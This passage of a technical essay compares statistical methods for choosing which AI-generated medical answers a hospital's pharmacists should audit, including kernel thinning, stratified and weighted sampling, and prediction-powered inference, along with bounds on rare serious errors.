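where *w*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of prompts *i* and *j*, with negative values set to zero. Every prompt in the pool counts according to how similar it is to its closest representative in the subset. A greedy algorithm that always adds the prompt with the largest gain reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

The table gives the average relative error in the models' scores, so a 5% error on a score of 60 is 3 points. The capability columns average the errors made separately on agentic, coding, instruction-following, knowledge and maths benchmarks. All the methods except random sampling use text embeddings.

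| Method | Overall, 80 prompts | By capability, 80 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts | By capability, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Random sampling | 8.4% | 21.3% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Clustering | 8.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| *k*-center | 13.9% | 29.0% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Determinantal process, cosine kernel | 12.9% | 40.5% | 11.8% | 39.5% |

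The *k*-center method repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen. A determinantal point process favours sets of prompts whose embeddings point in different directions. At 80 prompts, every text-based method except facility location did worse than random sampling on the capability measure. Choosing the hardest prompts was far worse than any of these, with an overall error of 69%.

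Part of facility location's lead over random sampling may come from the scoring. The overall score gives each of the 35 benchmarks equal weight, although one of them, MMLU-Pro, supplies 12,032 of the prompts. A uniform draw of 80 prompts would take about 16 from MMLU-Pro and miss many small benchmarks. The figures for random sampling fit this explanation. Going from 80 to 200 prompts should cut pure sampling error by more than a third, but the overall error fell only from 8.4% to 7.9%. In the main version of facility location, Yao and colleagues also set similarities between different benchmarks to zero, which encourages the method to cover all of them, but a version without that rule still beat random sampling. The hospital's failure rate gives every question equal weight, so a selection method can't gain this advantage there.

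The method also depends partly on model scores. The researchers used the scores of 12 models to tune how many of each prompt's similarities to keep, then tested the method on the other six. The hospital would have to guess that number, and would have no reference answers to embed with its patients' questions.

Results were less favourable when Ling and colleagues tested facility location and three other text-based methods on single benchmarks, keeping 20% of the questions. These methods often had much larger errors than random sampling, and their performance varied widely between benchmarks. A single benchmark is closer to the hospital's case than a collection of 35, so this result should probably count for more.

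The two studies also seem to disagree about whether text or model responses make better features. In Yao and colleagues' tests at 80 prompts, the overall error of facility location was 5.0% with text embeddings and 14.1% with embeddings learned from models' responses. The learned embeddings assign each prompt a list of hidden traits, and 18 models are too few to estimate those reliably. When the researchers learned the embeddings from different groups of models, the resulting similarities had a rank correlation as low as 0.30 on one benchmark. BestRand avoids this problem because it uses five raw scores per question and estimates no hidden traits. When error was measured by capability, the two kinds of embedding were about level at 200 prompts, at 11.3% for text and 10.7% for responses. The evidence is against fitting elaborate models to a few response records, not against using responses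 at all.

### Diverse is not the same as representative

Methods like *k*-center fail because they select for variety, which over-represents unusual answers. Suppose a pool has 100 answers. Ninety are nearly identical answers about alcohol and antibiotics, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The other ten answers each cover a different unusual drug and have a 50% chance of being wrong. The pool's expected failure rate is 6.8%. A method that selects ten answers for variety will take one about antibiotics and nine about unusual drugs, and the expected failure rate in that set is 45%.

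A representative set would have nine answers about antibiotics and one about an unusual drug, with an expected failure rate of 6.8%. Under a kernel that scores the antibiotics answers as identical and everything else as unrelated, the MMD is 0.09 for the representative set, 0.13 for a typical random set of ten, and 0.84 for the diverse set.

The formula for the MMD adds the similarity within the subset and subtracts twice the similarity between the subset and the pool. Methods that seek only variety reduce the first term and ignore the second, so they favor odd answers that resemble nothing else in the pool. Kernel thinning has to balance both terms. Facility location is somewhere in between. It favors answers that resemble many others, but once the subset includes one answer about antibiotics, a second adds almost nothing.

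Weighting can correct the bias of a diverse set. If the one antibiotics answer gets 90% of the weight and the other nine share the rest, the expected result is again 6.8%. But the estimate now depends mostly on a single verdict, so its standard error is about 13 percentage points, twice that of the representative set.

Removing near-duplicates is a common way to seek variety. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) links any two prompts whose embeddings are close, then looks for the largest set of prompts with no links between them. With a strict definition of "close", this removed 64% to 82% of the prompts, and the model rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98. A looser definition removed more prompts but lowered the correlation to between 0.67 and 0.81. The hospital would be nearer the second case, since going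 from 10,000 answers to 100 means removing 99%. Different random seeds usually gave nearly the same ranking, but a method can make the same error with every seed.

Duplicates in a benchmark are often accidents of how it was written, and there may be good reason to drop them. In the hospital's pool, however, duplicates show what patients ask most often. An auditor who removes them is estimating the failure rate per kind of question, which may be worth knowing but isn't the failure rate patients experience.

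### Trials with human judges

All the errors reported so far were measured with answer keys and automatic checks. The translation and summarization study by Zouhar and colleagues used human ratings, but to rank systems, not to estimate their averages. Its best selector for translation chose items on which an automatic quality metric ranked the systems in nearly the same order as on the whole test. For both translation and summarization, this selector needed about 71% as many items as random sampling to give an equally good human ranking. Choosing the items on which the systems' outputs differed most required 77% as many for translation and 89% for summarization.

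The selectors that saved nearly a third of the work on rankings were worse than random sampling at estimating a translation system's average human score. Random sampling had a mean error of 0.008, while the other methods had mean errors between 0.028 and 0.055.

Zouhar and colleagues also tried something much like BestRand. They drew up to 1,000 random subsets and kept the one that best reproduced the full ranking according to an automatic metric. Judged by human ratings, these subsets reproduced 91.6% to 91.7% of the pairwise comparisons between systems, compared with 91.6% for an ordinary random subset. The measure accounts for how certain each comparison is. When they picked the best subset using the human ratings themselves, which no real auditor could do, it reproduced 94% to 96%. Better subsets therefore existed, but this search couldn't find them with the automatic metric, even though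 the metric was among the best available for translation at the time.

This is a warning for the hospital, but it doesn't directly test the hospital's plan. The search was for a matching ranking, and BestRand's own results show that matching averages does little for rankings. The hospital needs to know whether matching the average of an automatic score improves the estimate of an average human score, and none of these trials measured that.

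Raters in the study spent under 10 seconds on the shortest translations and more than three minutes on the longest, and items that were hard for the systems also tended to take longer to rate. If a selection method favours difficult answers, reviewing 100 of them may take many more hours than reviewing 100 random ones. A representative set should take about as long as a random set of the same size.

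*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) compared 10 selection methods on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, using 18 models that process audio and produce speech. With 50 items, scores from the best method correlated at 0.934 with scores on the full set, compared with 0.856 for random sampling balanced across tasks. That method clustered items using their sound, their text and earlier models' scores together. Clustering on text alone reached 0.877 with 50 items, but with 200 items it did worse than random sampling, at 0.936 compared with 0.959. The combined method's advantage over text alone fits the earlier advice to add kernels on scores to kernels on wording.

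Next, 776 people each held a ten-minute conversation with one of seven models and rated it. Scores from the full benchmark and from the best 200-item subset both had a correlation of 0.85 with these ratings. We shouldn't expect a subset chosen to match a benchmark to track human opinion better than the benchmark does. Two models had the same benchmark score, 0.575, but one averaged 4.98 out of 6 for satisfaction and the other 4.21. Robotic speech came up in 43% of complaints and poor speech recognition in 9%, while the benchmarks mostly reward correct answers.

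Gan and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.98 by fitting weights to the items in a 100-item subset. That figure is inflated because six of the seven models in each correlation were also used to fit the weights. With only seven models, an observed correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.98. The raters were ordinary users, not professionals checking facts.

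### Choosing the size first

If selection gains so little, it may make more sense to focus on how many items to review. *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) uses seven models' scores to simulate 10,000 random subsets at each of several sizes, and records the largest error among the seven models for each subset. It then selects the size at which the next step up would reduce the 95th percentile of that error by less than about one percentage point. This gave 250 questions for a test of following instructions, 400 for school maths, and 1,500 each for MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

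At those sizes, the method of choosing questions made little difference. Across 100 subsets of each kind, uniform sampling, sampling by category and sampling by clusters of embeddings had average errors between 1.37 and 1.52 points on the instruction-following test. The average errors were between 1.48 and 1.59 points on school maths, and 0.85 for all the methods on MMLU.

Das and colleagues attribute this to the size of the subsets, which leaves little random variation for a better method to remove. Size can't be the whole explanation, because if the categories or clusters explained 30% of the variance in scores, sampling evenly from them would reduce the error by about 16%, whether the subset had 100 questions or 1,500. The results are easier to explain if a question's category or cluster does little to predict whether a model gets it wrong. If so, topic labels and text clusters may not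 be very useful features for the hospital either, even though the study's subsets were much larger than 100 items.

The stopping rule is poorly suited to an audit. It finds the point where extra items bring little improvement, but the error there may still be too large. For a model with an 8% failure rate, the rule would stop at 150 reviews if the hospital considered sizes in steps of 50, and at 300 in steps of 100. With 150 reviews, one audit in 20 would miss the true failure rate by more than 4.3 percentage points. The hospital would do better to choose an acceptable error and use the standard error to calculate how many reviews it needs.

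### From benchmark scores to pharmacists' verdicts

Benchmarks are a favourable setting for matched subsets. BestRand balances the difficulty that models share, so it can't help with mistakes peculiar to the model under audit. If two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.4, shared difficulty explains about 40% of the variance in one model's scores. Probes that captured 70% of that shared difficulty would explain 28% of the variance, which is roughly the share that BestRand removed on the text benchmarks at 2%.

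Expert verdicts contain noise that an answer key doesn't. If two pharmacists' verdicts on the same answers have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, features that would explain 28% of the variation in noise-free verdicts explain only about 17% of the variation in one pharmacist's. Matching then cuts the audit's error from 2.7 points to about 2.5, the same reduction that about 20 extra reviews would give. At GDPval's prices, those reviews would cost about $1,700. For matching to save money, the hospital would have to get 2,000 answers from its probe models and score them for less than that, with a judge accurate enough to preserve the gain.

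Some hospitals might do better with an automated judge that reads the audited model's own answers, since it can catch mistakes that the probe models don't share. But in the translation study, using a leading automatic metric to pick the best of up to 1,000 random subsets worked no better than drawing one at random, so there is reason to test the judge against real verdicts before relying on it.

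## From verdicts to a failure rate with an error bar

Suppose the pharmacists review 100 answers and fail eight of them. If the hospital drew those answers at random, it can report a failure rate of 8% with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which anyone can check. The formula for that standard error no longer applies if an algorithm chose the 100 answers to match the full set as closely as possible, even though the 8% may well be closer to the true rate.

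### Which steps keep the chances equal

An item's *inclusion probability* is the chance that the selection procedure puts it in the audit set. When the hospital draws 100 answers at random from 10,000, every answer has an inclusion probability of 1%. Because these probabilities are equal, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the sets the draw could produce equals the pool's failure rate, whatever the verdicts are. Calculating a standard error also requires the chance that each *pair* of answers appears together, because the errors from two verdicts can add up or cancel. Under random sampling, that chance is the same for every pair.

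Balanced halving keeps the inclusion probabilities equal. The first choice is a fair coin toss. After that, reversing every earlier choice reverses the sign of the imbalance, which reverses the odds of the next choice. Any sequence of choices is therefore as likely as the sequence of opposite choices, so each answer has a one-half chance of being kept. If the hospital draws 6,400 answers at random and halves them six times, each of the 10,000 answers has a 0.64/64 = 1% chance of ending up in any given candidate set.

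When a halving rule lacks this symmetry, Shetty and colleagues fix it by tossing a coin to decide whether to return the chosen half or the other one. Picking one of the 64 candidate sets at random has the same effect for a whole split, however the algorithm made it.

The chances of selection become unequal when KT-SWAP picks the candidate with the lowest MMD and starts swapping. Suppose a pool has 95 nearly identical answers, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and five unusual ones, each with a 50% chance. The expected failure rate is 4.4%. Under a kernel that treats the 95 as identical and everything else as unrelated, a set of ten with no unusual answers has an MMD of 0.05, and a set with one has an MMD of 0.10. Minimizing MMD will therefore always exclude the unusual answers, and the reported failure rate will average about 2%. Because the unusual answers have zero probability of being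 included, no weighting of the selected answers can correct for their absence.

Survey statisticians know this problem from designs that redraw a sample until it looks balanced. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) notes that items with extreme values have smaller inclusion probabilities under such designs, and that nobody can really compute those probabilities. BestRand, which keeps the best of 128 random draws, has the same problem.

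The hospital could estimate the probabilities by rerunning the whole selection and counting how often each answer appears. Measuring a 1% chance to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs, or roughly 80 hours on one processor core at half a minute per run. That is feasible, but it doesn't help with answers that never appear.

### Why the usual standard error is wrong

Equal inclusion probabilities make the estimate unbiased, but they don't guarantee that √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) is the right standard error. Suppose two of the four answers in the earlier pool are failures, where A and B concern dosage and C and D concern side effects. The table gives the typical error in the estimated failure rate, in percentage points, for four ways of choosing two answers.

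| How the auditor chooses | Error if A and B fail | Error if B and D fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always A and C | 0 | 50 |
| One coin toss between A with C and B with D | 0 | 50 |
| A separate coin toss within each topic | 0 | 35 |
| Any two at random | 29 | 29 |

The three balanced designs estimate the failure rate exactly when failures follow the topic, but do worse than random sampling when failures are split within each topic. With the single coin toss, every answer has a one-half probability of being selected, so the estimate is unbiased. But if B and D fail, the auditor sees either two passes or two failures, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero even though the estimate is off by 50 points.

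Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design*, prove a general version of this trade-off for experiments that divide people into two groups, where each person is equally likely to be in either group. Any design that reduces the error for some patterns of outcomes must increase it for others. The least robust design is to find the single best-balanced split and toss a coin to decide which group gets the treatment.

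In a real audit, the usual formula will more often overstate the error. If the kernel's features explain 30% of the variance in the verdicts and the set matches the pool on them, the true error is about 2.3 points, but the formula still gives 2.7, so the hospital couldn't show that its estimate is more accurate than that.

### Ten small sets instead of one large one

One way around this is to make several independent thinned sets and see how much their failure rates differ. To get ten sets of ten answers, the hospital would draw 5,120 answers at random, halve them nine times into 512 sets and pick one of those sets at random, then repeat this nine more times. About one audit in three will select at least one answer twice. The pharmacist then reviews that answer once, and its verdict counts twice.

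With *R* sets whose failure rates are *p̂*₁, …, *p̂*_R and average *p̂*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\hat p_r-\hat p)^2}$$

Suppose the ten sets contain 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 0 failures. The average failure rate is 8%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The formula uses only the differences between sets, so it makes no assumption about how the balancing works within a set.

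The same idea is standard in quasi-Monte Carlo, a family of methods that compute integrals from evenly spread points. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) recommends at least ten replicates and an interval based on Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of replicates. In the paper's simulations, this interval failed in only three of 2,400 test cases, and *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) reports that all three used five replicates. The hospital should treat its interval as approximate, because sets of ten answers with zero, one or two failures each give estimates that vary in larger steps than those for most integrals.

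Splitting the budget across several thinned sets makes the balance worse. In the best case, a thinned set's mismatch is inversely proportional to its size, so one set of 100 has a mismatch of 1/100, while the average of ten sets of ten has a mismatch of (1/10)/√10, or about 1/32. A random sample of 100 would have a mismatch of 1/10. If the features explain 30% of the variance, splitting matters little, because the standard error is about 2.3 points with one set or ten.

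A larger drawback is that the spread is estimated from only ten numbers, so a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. That gives ±5.2 points, compared with ±5.3 for random sampling. The hospital's estimate would be slightly better, but almost none of the improvement would show in the error bar.

It would not help to make ten thinned sets of 100 outputs and review a random ten from each, because a random tenth of a balanced set still has about 90% of the squared mismatch of an ordinary random sample of ten.

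### Weighting by inverse probability

Inclusion probabilities don't have to be equal, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero. If answer *i* has probability *π*ᵢ, the estimate

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{v_i}{\pi_i}$$

is unbiased, because an answer with half the chance of selection counts twice as much when it appears. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

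Suppose the hospital reviews 50 of its 2,000 dosage answers and 50 of the other 8,000, chosen at random within each group. The selection probabilities are 2.5% and 0.625%, so each dosage verdict represents 40 answers and each other verdict represents 160. If 16 dosage answers and one other answer fail, the raw failure rate is 17%, but the weighted estimate is (16 × 40 + 1 × 160)/10,000 = 8%.

If the true failure rates are 32% for dosage answers and 2% for the others, this design has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 for reviewing 20 dosage answers and 80 others, and 2.7 for random sampling. Verdicts on dosage answers vary more, so an extra review there removes more uncertainty. However, the weights can give a single verdict a large effect. One more failure among the other answers would raise the estimate by 1.6 points, and in a design with more extreme probabilities one verdict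 could dominate the result.

### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge can score all 10,000 answers, but its average score will inherit its mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of trusted labels to measure the average mistake and subtract it. If *f*(*x*) is the judge's score, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\;-\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(y_j)-v(y_j)\bigr)$$

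where the first sum covers the whole pool and the second covers the *m* answers that experts reviewed. The standard error is √(*σ*²_{f−v}/*m* + *σ*²_f/*n*), where *σ*²_{f−v} is the variance of the judge's mistakes and *σ*²_f is the variance of its scores.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of the pool. The pharmacists review 100 random answers and fail seven. The judge flagged five of those seven and four that the pharmacists passed. It flagged nine answers instead of seven, so its flag rate is 2 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 8%. The standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for the 7% estimate from the pharmacists' verdicts alone.

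The gain is small because failures are rare. With a yes-or-no judge, the variance of the judge's mistakes is roughly the share of answers on which it disagrees with the pharmacists, and the variance of the pharmacists' verdicts is only about 7%. A judge that agrees with the pharmacists on 90% of answers would therefore increase the standard error in this formula to about 3.2 points. Its agreement rate is lower than the 92% that a judge would reach by never flagging anything.

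Scaling down the judge's influence fixes this. The hospital can start from the pharmacists' 7% and add a fraction of the gap between the judge's average on the pool and its average on the reviewed answers. The best fraction in this example is 0.53, which gives 7% + 0.53 × (10% − 9%) = 7.5%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Survey statisticians have long used both the unscaled and scaled versions. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their estimator of an average is the *difference estimator* from survey sampling, which is closely related to regression estimators like the scaled version.

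With the best fraction, the correction reduces the squared error by a share of *R*², as much as perfect matching on the judge's score would. Doing both doesn't double the gain, because if the reviewed answers already have the same average score as the pool, the gap is zero and the correction changes nothing. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) cites earlier work in computer vision which found that stratified sampling similarly reduced what the correction could add.

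With the correction, the hospital can select answers at random and keep a simple error bar. The selection has to be random because the reviewed answers are used to estimate the judge's average mistake on the whole pool. The judge must also be fixed beforehand. If the hospital tunes it on the same 100 verdicts, its mistakes will look smaller than they are.

### Active testing

Active testing uses a *surrogate* model, which takes less compute to run, to choose the items whose expert labels will reduce the error most. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) sample items one at a time and are more likely to pick those for which the surrogate predicts a larger loss. They then reweight the results to remove the bias this introduces. Their surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. A 7-billion-parameter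 surrogate worked for a model ten times its size.

In tests on four text classification tasks with Llama 2 models, active testing reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, which means the typical miss shrank by about 18%. It did badly on one combination of model and task because of wrong labels. Of the 45 items on which the model's loss was highest, 75% had an incorrect label, and the method worked again after Berrada and colleagues removed the high-loss items. A mistaken verdict distorts the estimated failure rate most when its item has a large weight. The hospital knows each weight before the review, so it could ask a second pharmacist to check the answers with the largest weights.

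The reweighted losses depend on one another, so the study estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the losses from a single run. This method has no theoretical guarantee here. Its nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time. With at least 100 labels, coverage was about 94% in most runs, so the hospital's budget is just at the point where the method becomes reliable.

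Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this weighting on models that write out their answers, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the surrogate sometimes being confident where the target model is not. Such items are rarely selected, but when they are, their huge weights dominate the estimate.

Their own method uses *Neyman allocation*, which divides the pool into groups called strata and gives each a number of reviews proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. For the hospital's two groups, that means 45 dosage answers and 55 others. The standard deviations are unknown before the review, so Liu and colleagues estimate them in three steps:

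1. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Grouping the answers by meaning shows how much they disagree.
2. Questions on which all ten agree form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, ordered by disagreement.
3. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size times √(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.75, where *q* is the average share of answers in the largest group.

The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the factor lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and apart from rounding, no question is more than 1.7 times as likely to be selected as another. This prevents the extreme weights that spoiled the other approach. Selection within each stratum is random, so the estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is useless.

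| Benchmark | Random labels | Labels for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. For the hospital, that would mean 77 reviews instead of 100, saving about $2,000 at GDPval's prices. But all four benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, and advice about medicines is much harder to group by meaning.

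A further test on MMLU-Redux separated the two sources of the gain. Giving each stratum its proportional share of reviews reduced the squared error by 8.6% on average. Shifting reviews towards the uncertain strata increased the reduction to 16.3%, close to the 17.2% possible with the true standard deviations. Kernel thinning also makes the sample match the pool, so it can achieve something like the 8.6% reduction. The extra reduction from shifting reviews is out of its reach, because it aims to represent every part of the pool in proportion.

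### What each method assumes

| Method | Needed for an unbiased estimate | Needed for a gain over random sampling | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full kernel thinning | No general guarantee | A kernel that tracks the verdict | None |
| Several sets from random halving | Random choice between halves | A kernel that tracks the verdict | Spread between sets |
| Prediction-powered inference | Random reviews and a judge fixed beforehand | A judge that predicts the verdict | Simple formula |
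| Neyman allocation | Random reviews within each stratum | A good guess at where verdicts vary most | Formula, with at least two reviews per stratum |

With the last three methods, a poor kernel, judge or surrogate makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that pairs several sampling designs with matching estimators. One design uses the prices of a judge call and an expert review to calculate the inclusion probabilities that minimize error for a given budget.

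### Balance with known probabilities

An auditor can also choose a balanced sample while knowing each item's probability of selection. The Gram-Schmidt walk, which Carrell and colleagues use in their thinning method, starts with every item equally likely to join either of two groups. Each step shifts several items' chances of joining the first group at once, in a combination that disturbs the balance as little as possible, until at least one item's group is settled. The direction of each shift is random, with odds that keep every item's chance the same on average. For instance, if an item's chance can rise by 0.2 or fall by 0.3, it rises with probability 0.6. Each item therefore ends up in either group with a probability of exactly one half.

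Harshaw and colleagues add a setting *φ*, between 0 and 1, that limits how much the error can grow if the features turn out to be irrelevant. The worst-case squared error is at most 1/*φ* times that of a fully random split, so with *φ* = 0.8 it is at most 25% higher. They also derive error bars that hold in finite samples, but these can be far too wide when the design is weighted toward balance.

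The *cube method*, published by Deville and Tillé in 2004, does the same for any inclusion probabilities the auditor chooses. It looks for a sample in which the weighted total of each chosen feature equals the pool's total. According to *Exact balanced random imputation for sample survey data* (2016), the balanced part of the procedure leaves no more items undecided than there are features, and a final step settles those while keeping the sample approximately balanced. Ten features are therefore manageable with 100 reviews but too many for sets of ten, so the cube method doesn't combine well with splitting the budget. The probability that two items are both selected is also intractable to compute, so auditors have to rely on approximate standard errors.

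The hospital could get much of the benefit with a simpler method, stratifying the answers by whether the judge flagged them. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 answers, of which 60% are failures, and misses 200 failures among the other 9,000. Neyman allocation would assign 27 reviews to the flagged answers and 73 to the rest, for a standard error of 1.8 points, about the same as from 220 random reviews. Few judges are likely to be that accurate on open-ended medical advice. With a less accurate judge, the standard error would be larger, but the estimate would still be unbiased and the verdicts within each stratum would still give a valid standard error. The hospital could also use the cube method within each stratum to balance topic and answer length.

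## Rare failures that a representative set leaves out

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, such as a dose that could kill a patient. The hospital's pool of 10,000 holds about ten such answers, and a random audit set of 100 includes none of them about 90% of the time. If the set includes one, the estimated rate is 1%, ten times too high.

A set of 100 equally weighted verdicts can only give a rate of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, the closest of these is 0%, so the most representative audit set contains no serious errors.

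### How matching shares out 100 places

If a kernel scores answers in the same group as identical and answers in different groups as unrelated, the audit set with the lowest MMD gives each group one place for every 100 answers it has in the pool. Any places left over go to the groups with the largest remainders. A group of 1,030 answers gets ten places and has a remainder of 30. A group of ten serious errors gets no place at first and has a remainder of ten, so it will probably be left out. As with the five unusual answers in the previous section, a better search for the lowest MMD only makes this exclusion more reliable.

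Random halving without swaps can still select the errors, since every answer keeps a 1% chance of selection. But with ten errors, the chance of selecting at least one is at most 10%, however good the balancing is. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of errors.

| Near-identical errors in the pool | Chance that a random set contains one | Highest possible chance with equal inclusion probabilities |
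|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 100% |
| 200 | 87% | 100% |

Matching can therefore help once a group has 100 answers, because its proportional share of the review set is then one full place. A random set misses a group of that size 36% of the time, while a well-matched set can always include it. This works only if the kernel groups the errors together, separately from correct answers. If each wrong dose sits among hundreds of correct answers that differ from it by one digit, the errors don't form a group, and each has about the same chance of selection as in a random draw.

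In *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, Williamson and Henderson (2020) point out that a small matched set is likely to leave outliers unexplained. One remedy is to add the "criticisms" of MMD-critic, which are the pool items *x* with the largest values of

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x,x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m k(x,y_j)$$

This is the average similarity of *x* to the pool minus its average similarity to the audit set. It would pick out the missing errors if all the other answers formed a single group, but it may not in a more varied pool. The ten errors score 0.001, while the group of 1,030 answers with ten places in the audit set scores 0.103 − 0.100 = 0.003, so that group's members are picked first. Criticisms show where the audit set has too few answers, and the shortfall for a tiny group is always small.

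### What zero failures in 100 reviews supports

If the true rate of serious errors is *π*, then *n* independent random reviews find none with probability (1 − *π*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for small medical trials, sets this probability equal to *α* and solves for the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$\pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With *n* = 100 and *α* = 0.05, the limit is 2.95%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A clean random audit of 100 therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. A rate of 2% is still plausible, since 13% of audits would come back clean at that rate. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean reviews, which would cost roughly $258,000 at GDPval's prices.

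Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If the failure rate is either *p*₁ or *p*₀, a clean audit of *n* outputs multiplies the odds of *p*₁ by ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ⁿ. If the hospital initially considers rates of 8% and 4% equally likely, a clean audit of 100 outputs lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 1.4%. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same audit lowers it only from 50% to 49%.

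The limit also covers only errors that the pharmacists would notice. If they catch 80% of serious errors, the limit after a clean audit is 3.7% instead of 2.95%.

### Why a thinned set doesn't inherit the bound

The formula (1 − *π*)ⁿ gives the probability that *n* independent random draws contain no failures when the true failure rate is *π*. It doesn't apply to a set chosen to minimise MMD, which can contain no failures every time, even when the true rate is above 3%.

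For example, suppose eight common topics make up 9,600 of the hospital's answers, four with 1,150 answers each and four with 1,250. Ten unusual drugs have 40 answers each, and all 400 are wrong, so the true error rate is 4%. Every common topic has a remainder of 50 and every unusual drug has a remainder of 40, so the eight leftover places all go to the common topics. The best-matched set therefore contains no errors, even though its MMD is only 0.019, compared with 0.094 for a typical random set. A random audit of this pool would find no errors less than 2% of the time.

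Without random selection, finding no failures in 100 reviewed answers proves very little about the other 9,900. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what the verdicts alone establish from what the sampling design adds. Here, the verdicts alone are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 99% across all 10,000 answers.

Using several independent thinned sets, as in the previous section, restores only a weak guarantee. Errors may be bunched so that a set of ten contains either none or many. In the worst case, each set of ten gives the auditor no more information than a single random review would. Ten clean sets then support only the claim that the error rate is below 26%. An auditor who wants the 3% statement should draw the 100 answers at random.

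### Reviewing more of what a judge flags

An automated judge can find likely errors much faster than random sampling. Suppose it flags 200 of the 10,000 answers, including eight of the ten serious errors. The pharmacists review 50 flagged answers and 50 others, chosen at random within each group. On average, they find two serious errors among the flagged answers, compared with 0.1 in a random audit of 100 answers.

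Weighting the verdicts by inverse probability keeps the estimated rate unbiased. Each flagged verdict represents 200/50 = 4 answers, and each of the others represents 9,800/50 = 196. If two flagged answers and none of the others have serious errors, the estimate is

$$\frac{2\times 4+0\times 196}{10{,}000}=0.08\%$$

This is close to the true 0.1%, and well below the 1% steps of an equally weighted set.

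The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the two missed errors account for most of the uncertainty. There is about a 1% chance that the 50 unflagged reviews include one of them, which would raise the estimate by almost 2 percentage points. The true standard error is 0.20 points, compared with 0.31 for random sampling. But a standard error calculated from these verdicts would be only 0.05 points, because the reviews of unflagged answers found no errors and therefore showed no variation. The hospital should also report an upper limit on the error rate in the unflagged group. With no errors in 50 reviews, that limit is 5.8%, about twice what a random audit of 100 answers with no errors would give, because reviewing flagged answers left fewer reviews for the rest.

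The best split for estimating the rate would be 22 flagged answers and 78 others. Reviewing 100 flagged answers and no others would find the most errors, four on average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise assigns fewer human reviews to groups where the LLM judge predicts human ratings well, and finds the largest savings when the judge's accuracy differs widely between groups.

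Pinterest has used a finer version of this design every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to banned content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a classifier's risk score. In three policy areas, including the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

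Sampling that emphasizes risk too heavily can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.5% of items broke the rules and drew samples of 10,000. Including the risk score in the sampling made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to 20% of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The few violations with low scores had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

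False alarms also matter more when errors are rare. If 0.1% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000 produces about as many false alarms as real detections. This is true of pharmacists as well as the language model Pinterest uses for most of its labels. The second check suggested earlier for heavily weighted verdicts therefore matters most in the unflagged group.

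### Making rare answers more common

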